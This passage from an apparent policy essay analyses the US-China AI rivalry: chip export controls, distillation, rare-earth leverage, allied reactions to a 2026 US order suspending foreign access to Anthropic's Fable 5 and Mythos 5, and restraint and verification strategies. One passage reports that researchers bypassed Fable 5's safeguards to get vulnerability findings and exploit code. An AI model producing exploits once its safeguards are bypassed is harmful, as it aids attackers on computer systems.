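Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* makes the plainest case that the controls have worked. It argues that China had wanted its own chips since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition, but they forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware just as AI was taking off. The most advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cost 40 to 50 per cent more to make than TSMC's equivalents, and SMIC reportedly gets about a third as many working chips from each batch. The AI company Zhipu had so little computing power that it cut new sign-ups for its coding service to a fifth of their earlier rate. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that Chinese founders name the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main constraint on their progress.

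CSIS draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that American controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. It cites a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but this is weak evidence for either side because the controls began in October and can explain little of that year's fall.

Both views can be right, since one is about how much computing power China has now and the other is about how fast its industry is growing. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of the Chinese market at zero. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If Chinese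 companies had been free to buy any chips they wanted, they would probably have more computing power today and Huawei would be much weaker.

Which effect matters more depends on when AI becomes decisive, if it ever does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, China's own chips would come too late to balance American power, and export controls would have helped the American bid. If it arrived in the late 2030s, Washington might have given up its hold over Chinese industry for a few years' delay. A Brookings commentary makes this condition explicit in its title, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*.

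### The chips that Beijing turned away

When the United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, it inadvertently tested whether Chinese companies were buying from Huawei only because they could not get anything better. Many tried to return to Nvidia, but the Chinese government held them back.

An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, with more memory. The nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 would therefore have given China roughly as much computing power as Huawei will produce in the whole year. About 600,000 of them were stranded in Hong Kong. Brookings describes Beijing approving some imports, with conditions meant to protect the drive for self-reliance. But CSIS reports that officials encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring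 on America* finds that opposition to a return to American suppliers has often come from Chinese agencies and industry associations.

Forgoing Nvidia's H200 chips hurt China's AI companies at a time when they were turning customers away. It is the clearest case of China accepting economic harm to depend less on the United States. Ordinary protectionism was part of the motive, since every H200 sold would have been a lost sale for Huawei. But Beijing had wanted to protect its chipmakers since 2014 and had still let Nvidia take 90 per cent of the market.

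Unsteady American policy gave Beijing another reason to resist. A Chinese company that had built its data centres around the H200 would have lost its supply, through no fault of its own, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chip in November 2026. Waltz's two objections are connected here, because the stronger state's capricious conduct made costly resistance look prudent to the weaker one.

### Models and copying

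Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 per cent. A gap in test scores can shrink because the tests have become too easy, and the newspaper had reason to choose a flattering number. But Paul Scharre (2026), an American defence analyst who wants tighter controls, thinks Chinese models trail by only a few months and calls the position "essentially technological parity".

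Scharre's explanation is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large-scale attempts to distill their models. FDD adds that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, built its flagship models on Nvidia chips bought before the controls or rented abroad. So the strong Chinese models of 2025 owed a lot to American technology. DeepSeek has since become somewhat less dependent on it. It optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access.

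China's AI models are hard to see as a response to American policy. China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a 2017 plan, five years before the American export controls, and its companies compete for customers as American ones do. The models matter more to whether a lead can last. If rivals can copy most of an advance within months, no country will easily get far enough ahead to dominate. American companies can make copying harder by keeping their best models private, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done. Scharre hopes such restrictions could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, which he considers a useful head start but not an enduring advantage, while Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead.

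### Rare earths

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Japan accused China of holding back shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, before the AI rivalry. Since 2023, however, China's export restrictions have closely followed American and allied ones.

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands tightened its rules on chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences from August. In December 2024, one day after Washington extended its chip controls, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to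 subsidiaries of the companies on it, China announced a far wider scheme that covered even foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and each government suspended its newest measure for a year.

China's export controls on rare earths have been its clearest and most effective responses to American moves, although the tariffs that prompted the April 2025 controls had little to do with AI. The threat to magnet supplies got Washington to shelve a new export control within weeks, while Huawei's factories have not won any concession. China was using power it already had rather than gaining more. That leverage may also fade, because the United States and its partners now have a strong reason to build their own refineries, just as American controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry.

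### Offers to other states

External balancing would mean China gathering other countries against the American lead. Xi Jinping has been trying to do this, at least in speeches. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build up their own AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform as an alternative to expensive Western systems.

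Xi's offers have so far drawn little visible commitment. The Daily Jagran names no government that joined either of the BRICS schemes. India, which hosted the BRICS summit, is spending on its own computing capacity and prefers flexible national rules to strict global ones. The United States initiated the declaration on sensitive technologies released just before the APEC summit, which nine other countries signed. Taiwan, which makes the chips China most needs, was considering in June whether to criminalize unauthorized exports of them to China, according to The Decoder. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished Qi's article a week later as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which shows sympathy but doesn't commit Russia to anything.

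China's shortage of chips limits what it can promise other countries. It can give models away, and Asia Society puts Chinese models at nearly 30 per cent of the world's use of open-source AI. But a country that wants its own data centres needs hardware, and Huawei cannot yet make enough for China itself. And a developer in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model does not commit Brazil to anything. Wide use might still matter in the long run, since the White House assumes in its own plan that whoever has the most users will set the world's standards.

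### How Beijing reads American aims

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, along with tighter curbs on Chinese companies to preserve the American lead. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* summarizes a China Daily editorial that called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes Global Times as writing of a "silent AI Cold War".

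Beijing finds statements like these useful and might make them even if it were not afraid. The China Daily editorial also welcomed the planned American talks and urged cooperation in areas where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

The experts in state media offer more reasoning. Several quoted by Qi think the American quarrel over speeding up or slowing down is not a real one, because both sides aim to preserve American hegemony. Officials such as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, reject a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. Company leaders ask for a slowdown but also want China held back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they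 would do to others.

A party newspaper chose these experts, so they are not independent witnesses, but their reasoning can still be judged on its merits. They are right that Amodei paired restraint at home with pressure on China, and a Chinese reader could reasonably notice this. But it doesn't show that the safety concern is a disguise, since someone can sincerely fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) tries to support the charge of disguise by pointing out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models and share offerings, but that is at most evidence of mixed motives.

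The experts in Qi's article worry about markets, supply chains and who writes the rules. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports similar experts objecting to "winner-takes-all" thinking about technology. None of the experts in Qi's article mentions missiles, a disarming strike or the fall of the Chinese government. They may be avoiding these subjects, and military planners do not brief newspapers. Still, China publicly expresses fear of a competitor dominating in much the way American officials describe in their own plans. It does not yet express fear of the decisive superiority that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

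Edemilson Paraná gives a more even-handed account in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. This can happen even if neither government wants escalation.

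On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body under China's internet regulator released a new version of the country's AI safety framework. The framework may be a better guide to official thinking than the editorial. It warns that AI shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that its speed and direction might escape human control. Chinese officials evidently take seriously the process on which Aschenbrenner's whole plan depends, though in this document they treat it as a hazard rather than a prize.

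### Whether China is racing

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They point out that American technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

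China's choices suggest that its government does not expect superintelligence within a few years. If it did, it would hardly leave chips equivalent to eight months of Huawei's production sitting in Hong Kong. It would probably also concentrate its computing power in one or two laboratories, but the reported national network is meant to serve hospitals, transport and city government as well. And it would not let Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone, including Americans, to download.

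Whether China is pursuing superintelligence remains unsettled. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, after the head of Alibaba had named it as his company's ultimate goal. Public silence is weak evidence that China has no such project, since the Soviet Union did not announce its bomb project. But a secret Chinese effort on the American scale would need a great many chips, and Huawei probably makes too few to supply one unless China has access to far more smuggled and rented chips than anyone has estimated.

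If China is not racing, the alarm objection loses some of its force, because Waltz expected rivals to fear what a leader might become. Chinese leaders may be alarmed only about dependence on American suppliers, and would keep resisting patiently even if the American lead grew. Or the real alarm may not have started, because they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Stalin kept his bomb project small until Hiroshima, then expanded it enormously within two weeks. Signs of a similar reaction in China would be sudden secrecy, a single national project, an end to open models and a scramble for any available foreign chips. None of these had appeared by November 2026.

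The same evidence also weakens the case for racing. Advocates' main reply to critics is that China would race whatever the United States did, but a China that turns chips away does not seem to be racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing might feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

### What would count as a loss of American security

Chinese resistance does not by itself make the United States less safe. To show that pursuing superiority has backfired, critics would have to show that Americans are more exposed to harm than they would have been without it.

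Such harm is most likely to come through rare earths. Scharre reports that the war with Iran used up about half of the American stock of Patriot missiles, and that replacing them will take years. Missiles need magnets made from metals that China controls. If Beijing withheld export licences during the rebuilding and cited the chip controls as its reason, the pursuit of an AI lead would have directly weakened American defences. A milder version of this happened in October 2025, when Washington yielded to Chinese pressure on a control it thought necessary for its security.

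Evidence from chips would come more slowly. The controls will have backfired if Chinese companies make enough good AI chips for China's armed forces sooner than expected from their slow progress between 2014 and 2022, and if American suppliers have by then permanently lost their hold over China. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this will not happen before 2030. If China is still short of computing power in the mid-2030s, supporters of the controls will have been right.

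A Chinese nuclear build-up would be the most serious evidence against the strategy, and also the easiest to misread. Satellite images showed China building large new fields of missile silos in 2021, before the chip controls and before most governments were thinking about superintelligence. A build-up would therefore count against the strategy only if it went beyond that earlier path and Chinese leaders tied it to American AI or to the missile shield that Trump wants. Scharre's warning that the American military edge is shrinking does not count against the strategy, because he blames cheap drones and the worldwide spread of commercial AI, which would have eroded that edge even if Washington had never tried to hold China back.

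## American allies and the June 2026 suspension of model access

China is a rival, so its suspicion of an American lead does little to test Waltz's larger claim that even friendly states will fear a power they cannot check. A better test came in June 2026, when the US government abruptly cut off foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from Anthropic's two most capable models. Allied politicians expressed alarm, but over the next five months their governments did little that they had not already planned.

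### What Washington ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

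The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to the two models and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), published by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

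Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. The company says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It has an interest in saying so, though it names the models it tested. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

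Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that nobody had used these grounds for a requirement covering every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

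Three days later Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models for testing. Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune 2026). At first, only American organizations regained access to Mythos 5, the more useful model for cyber defence.

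### Caution or caprice

Some of this was ordinary caution. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A government has good reason to act quickly when it hears that the safeguards on such a system have failed. In this case, the government relented once Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

But the danger does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since a way around safeguards works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad. Lutnick probably targeted foreigners because export-control law was the tool he had. Trump's executive order of 2 June on advanced AI had set up only voluntary cooperation, and the department had no evident power to recall a model from American users. If so, the allies lost access because of a gap in American domestic law. Britain lost its atomic partnership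 with the United States in much the same way in 1946, because of an American domestic dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Earlier in the year, according to *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), the administration had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" because the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and Anthropic had gone to court. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the order, but a minister in Tokyo or Berlin could not rule it out. Waltz meant this uncertainty by a policy on which others cannot rely.

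The comparison with chip policy is also awkward for Washington, because officials cut off every company in Europe in an afternoon but took eighteen months to close the loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips.

The suspension ended quickly, perhaps partly because it also hurt Americans. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about it within a week. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from Canadian ones, fewer Americans would have had reason to complain, and an order against foreigners alone might have lasted longer. AI companies now have a strong incentive to build a way to check users' nationality.

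### What the allies did

European officials and politicians sharply criticized the suspension. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A German member of the European Parliament said Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanding Fable 5 back and faster work on Dutch models.

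Some of this was posturing. Several of the most outspoken French politicians were running for president, and a British MP complained that hospitals had been piloting the model, which had been on sale for only three days.

The fear also predated the suspension. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, connects it to American tariffs and the demand that Denmark give up Greenland. The European Commission had published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, and PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) shows that Canada had followed by 5 June. *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the think tank CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects for national AI in 67 countries and the EU by the middle of 2026. Of these, 41 were new in the first half of the year, which had less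 than three weeks left when the suspension came. Waltz was right that friends would be afraid, but the suspension cannot have caused most of the measures they were taking.

The table groups the main responses by type. Balancing here means paying to depend less on the United States, and bandwagoning means seeking a share of American AI on American terms. Hedging means keeping options with both sides so neither can cut the state off completely.

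| Who | What | When | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Target of €422 billion for chips, cloud, data centres and AI over a decade | 3 June, before the suspension | Balancing, mostly unfunded |
| France | Mistral tool for the civil service; ChapsVision to replace Palantir in domestic intelligence | 16 June | Balancing, on a small scale |
| G7 governments | Talks on "trusted partner" access to American models | 15–17 June | Bandwagoning |
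| Canada | Up to $1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere | Late October | Balancing |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Data centres built with Nvidia and, in the UAE, OpenAI | Since 2025 | Bandwagoning |
| India | Own language models; membership of an American-led supply-chain alliance | Joined in February | Hedging |
| Singapore | Own open models; cloud deals with Google and Alibaba | Ongoing | Hedging |

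France comes closest to a direct response. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, quote the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, who said France could not depend on "the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off Anthropic's models. But a government is unlikely to choose software for an intelligence agency in four days, so France probably used the suspension to explain a decision already under way. Palantir replied that its contract with the agency was still in force, having been renewed in late 2025 for several years.

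Canada has made the clearest new financial commitment since June. It is investing up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that had merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and gets a say in the company's future in return, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada. The investment is about 0.2 per cent of the $725 billion that American technology companies plan to spend on AI this year, or less if it is in Canadian dollars. Nvidia is also an investor in Cohere.

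The European target is much larger, at roughly $49 billion a year, but the Commission has not said who will pay. Its proposed rules would reserve only about a tenth of public cloud contracts for suppliers that meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, blames American pressure for weakening an earlier version. If she is right, the United States has helped limit Europe's effort to depend on it less.

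The same governments were meanwhile asking to regain access to the models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes a scheme that would exempt a few approved countries from the ban. French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, left it expecting wider access within weeks. By asking for an exemption, these governments accepted that Washington decides who gets the technology.

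Japan and South Korea, which like India belong to the American-led alliance Pax Silica, had already been combining the two approaches. Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national AI models, and that October Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. In December 2025, the Japanese press reported that the government planned to spend about a trillion yen over five years on a domestic AI developer. Korea's national models will run mostly on American chips.

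Companies have moved even less than governments. The French defence firm Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica signed cloud agreements with Google in May, before the suspension, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national science centre, told the magazine that most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty. Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge" amount of interest after the suspension, but Cohere sells an alternative and would be expected to say that.

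### Why alarm produced so little

One explanation is that the allies have no real alternative, so their governments' fear will make no difference. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites. A Counterpoint Research survey in August found that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92 per cent of national language models. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, says that Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years, and that Germany generates no more electricity than it did in 1985.

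The argument is weaker than it seems, because a country can benefit from having its own model even if it isn't the best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the best American model is worth 100 to a country that has no alternative. Washington can then demand concessions worth up to 100 by threatening to cut off access. If the country has its own model worth 70, that limit falls to 30. The domestic model provides this protection even if hardly anyone uses it, and a civil service that mostly drafts letters may not notice the difference in quality. Chatham House, as summarized by 聯合新聞網, similarly concludes that middle powers cannot achieve full independence but can control parts of the supply chain and gain bargaining strength from doing so.

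The suspension was mild by this measure. The allies lost the best models for 18 days but could still use the next best, Anthropic's older systems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That may be why so few of them made costly changes. But those substitutes were American too, and Washington could have withdrawn them with the same kind of letter.

A good fallback is also worth less as the lead grows. If the American model were worth 1,000 to an ally and the ally's own model 100, the threat to withhold the American one would be worth 900. In cyber defence the gap may already matter, because an attacker with the best model can look for flaws that a defender with the second best will miss. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) reports that France worried about allies being denied these models just when they needed them to protect power, water and health networks. If the United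 States had decisive superiority, a fallback would protect nobody. The allies' weak response is therefore poor evidence that they trust the United States.

Open Chinese models could offer allies an alternative, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. But no government can guarantee that the next version will be available. 聯合新聞網 cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials are considering limits on the use of China's best models abroad. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen similarly warns that companies may stop releasing open models whenever it suits them.

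### Whether a coalition survives the fear of being cut off

The suspension is a particular problem for Amodei's entente strategy because the coalition would offer its members a share in AI's benefits. In June Washington withdrew that share from allies and adversaries alike by suspending their access to models made by Amodei's company, Anthropic. Anthropic objected to the procedure, though it thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process.

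No country is known to have left Pax Silica or any other American technology partnership over the suspension. A coalition can apparently survive one scare, especially a short one, if its members lack better alternatives. Members are more likely to stay but cooperate less. A government that expects another cut-off will fund its own second-rate supplier even when pooling the money with allies would buy more, and will be slower to give up any leverage it has over the United States. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, expects American control to bring more influence in the short term but less later, as allies find other suppliers.

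The proposed remedies differ in how much they would constrain the US government. A "trusted partners" scheme like the one Lutnick used for Mythos 5 gives allies little assurance, because he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thinks Europe cannot build rivals to Fable 5, would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres. But a contract with an American company cannot stop the US government from ordering that company to suspend access, and Anthropic obeyed such an order within hours. Röttger seems to recognise this, since he also wants credible threats of trade retaliation.

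Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has proposed that middle powers pool their computing and use their companies' place in the supply chain as a bargaining chip. The Dutch lithography firm ASML is the obvious example. But Washington can cut off a model in an afternoon, while a Dutch refusal to sell new machines would probably take months to do harm, because chip factories can keep using the machines they have. Such a threat might deter a long suspension but would do little about a short one during a cyberattack.

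A stronger guarantee would be to keep copies of the models' weights in data centres that allied governments control on their own soil. Those governments could then keep using the models even if Washington changed its mind, although it could still withhold the next generation. Every extra copy would give Chinese spies another target, so American officials who want to protect a lead would object. They would have to choose between keeping sole control of that lead and giving allies a reason to help them preserve it.

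## Restraint as the alternative strategy

Anyone who objects to seeking American superiority in AI has to propose an alternative that withstands the same scrutiny. One candidate is restraint, an existing school of American foreign policy. Most of its members are defensive realists who think that two oceans and a nuclear arsenal make the country very safe, that it has fought too many wars since 1991, and that its alliances may drag it into more. Writers who apply this outlook to AI or to China disagree about whether Washington should cut its commitments abroad, limit its aims towards China, or slow the AI race itself.

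### Fewer commitments and faster AI

Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of CSIS favour cutting American commitments. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), they argue that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, which they judge by whether a China with powerful AI could threaten the American homeland. They think it could not, because the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent. They also expect AI, like nuclear weapons, to have several centres of power. By their test, Americans would lose money and prestige if China led in factory robots, but they would not be in danger.

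Lonergan and Jensen would focus on the domestic economy, with more computing power, cheaper energy and light regulation. The United States would still have to buy advanced chips from places such as Taiwan and South Korea, and China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium. The dispute over critical minerals persuaded them that trade restrictions are a risky basis for AI strategy, so they prefer a less punitive trade policy. They would welcome a Europe that relied less on American protection. They also expect looser networks of governments, companies and sovereign wealth funds to form around the supply of AI. They think drones could replace enough soldiers to shrink the defence budget.

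Advocates of restraint admit that parts of their programme conflict. A domestic focus appeals to economic nationalists, but tariffs, limits on sharing data abroad and restrictive immigration rules would hurt American AI. Technology companies would press for deregulation but resist any policy that cut them off from foreign markets and talent.

A larger difficulty is that Lonergan and Jensen propose restraint for the armed forces but not for AI, where they still want the United States to strive for global leadership. A Chinese planner would see fewer American ships and more American data centres. This would reassure China if it mainly fears bases and trade restrictions, but not if it comes to fear superintelligence. Lightly regulated American companies might even reach decisive superiority first, giving a president unbalanced power he had not sought. Foreigners would have just as much reason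 to worry about how he used it.

The argument for restraint rests mostly on nuclear deterrence, which Lonergan and Jensen largely take as given. Aschenbrenner and Amodei deny that deterrence would survive superintelligence, so the argument depends on sceptics of that view, such as Fearon, being right. Deterrence also protects the American homeland better than it protects Taiwan. Lonergan and Jensen count Taiwan among the suppliers that the United States cannot easily replace, but an economic partnership would not defend Taiwan's chip factories against an invasion.

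### Limited aims towards China

In *Hedging on Hegemony* (2025), Stephen Walt, a defensive realist at Harvard, starts from the opposite worry, that China will try to dominate Asia. He thinks such an attempt would probably fail and that Washington can therefore respond calmly. In The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), he lists earlier attempts at regional dominance by France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, Germany twice, and Japan. Most ended in catastrophe because alarmed states allied against the state seeking dominance and nationalism made conquered peoples hard to control.

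The United States in the Western Hemisphere is his exception. It was far from the other great powers, which were busy with one another, and it grew strong over a century. Native American nations were often divided, and European diseases had weakened them. American presidents also worked to reassure European governments. A country seeking decisive AI superiority would have almost none of these advantages, since it would be moving fast and its main rival would be watching closely. It might avoid one problem of earlier bids, though, because a country can build data centres without occupying foreign territory.

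Walt disagrees with Lonergan and Jensen about alliances. He wants American forces to stay in Asia and help China's neighbours balance against it, but he would limit American aims. He says governments gamble on hegemony partly because they see an opportunity and partly because they come to believe that the world is hostile to them. American officials make such a gamble by China more likely when they talk of ending Communist Party rule. He advises both countries against seeking "an ultimate victory or permanent supremacy", which rules out Aschenbrenner's plan.

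Walt and the economist Dani Rodrik have proposed that the two governments manage their rivalry by agreeing on some things that neither will do to the other and bargaining over matters such as trade. Each could also act alone to protect itself, but only as far as protection requires and without trying to weaken the other. Applied to chip policy, this limit would allow the United States to keep advanced chips from the Chinese armed forces. It would rule out Sullivan's 2022 aim of "as large of a lead as possible" because that aim sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

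Walt has since become less confident. In the 2025 interview he conceded that American trade wars with Asian partners might undermine the balance against China and make his article "look silly in 30 years". Eleven months later he published *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening* (2026). According to its summary, there were always reasons to doubt this possibility "until now". If he is right, responding calmly is riskier than it used to be.

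### Safety work that needs little trust

Rendall and colleagues favor restraining the AI race. They point out that the United States could lose a race it had started. They want the United States and China to research AI safety together, beginning by including Chinese experts in existing international forums. Whichever country first built superintelligence would then be more likely to know how to control it.

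Advocates of restraint also think that one country can do a lot alone. When many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides what happens to everybody. This is a serious problem in AI, since a 2020 survey found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries. But a single state can also make everyone safer. If it learns how to keep advanced AI under control and publishes the method, others have good reason to adopt it, because no government wants to lose control of its systems or wants a rival to lose control of its own. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Publishing safety research would not require a treaty or inspectors, and it would be some evidence of good intentions.

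The comparison is limited because a permissive action link made no Soviet bomb more powerful, whereas some safety research makes AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems safer. The method later helped to turn language models into popular products. American safety research might therefore speed up Chinese AI. Even a Chinese superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly would be under the control of a rival of the United States.

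### If China pulled ahead instead

Waltz's argument applies to China as well as the United States. If nobody could check China, it would probably act arbitrarily and expand its aims, and the Chinese people would have fewer ways to restrain their government than Americans have to restrain theirs. If American restraint allowed China to gain decisive superiority, it would bring about the outcome the critics warn against. Restraint is therefore safe only as long as neither country can gain such superiority.

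At present, copying makes China less likely to pull far ahead. Chinese companies have learned much from American models, so they would probably make slower progress if American companies slowed down. They are also short of chips. If China did get ahead, American companies could copy its models and would have far more hardware to run them on. This gives the United States more room for restraint than advocates of racing usually admit, at least until Chinese chips improve.

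But some of this safety comes from the export controls that Lonergan and Jensen want to soften. Selling China the best American chips would ease its fear of dependence, but it would also remove the main obstacle to a Chinese breakaway. Restraint in trade therefore conflicts with restraint in AI, and anyone who wants the United States to slow its AI development has a good reason to support keeping the tightest chip limits for now.

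Copying would also help least when it mattered most. A company cannot imitate the answers of a model that its maker keeps private, and in an intelligence explosion the leader might have built a better model before a thief could use a stolen one.

The two governments could instead agree to limits and check that both obey them. How good the checks must be depends on where each country starts. Suppose that a 12-month lead would be decisive and that both countries have stopped AI development. If one cheats, it gains a month of progress every month until the other notices and restarts. Suppose also that the United States began seven months ahead, roughly Epoch AI's estimate. China would have to cheat for 19 months to close that gap and build a 12-month lead, so the United States would be safe if it noticed and restarted sooner. The United States would need to cheat for only five months, so China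 would have to notice and restart in less than five.

Inspections that satisfied Washington could leave Beijing badly exposed, as the Baruch Plan would have left Moscow. If an eight-month lead were decisive, China would have only one month to react, whereas each country would have the full 12 months if they started level. A close balance makes an agreement easier for both sides to police.

It is unclear whether inspectors could work that fast. A large data centre is easy to see from space, but inspectors also have to learn what its chips are doing, and governments may not accept such intrusive monitoring. Rendall and colleagues report calls for limits on superintelligence and for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI development, and they treat verification as a key problem for any such agreement. If, as they expect, superintelligence eventually needs only ordinary hardware, counting chips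 would work only temporarily, though perhaps for a long time.

### Strategies for several futures

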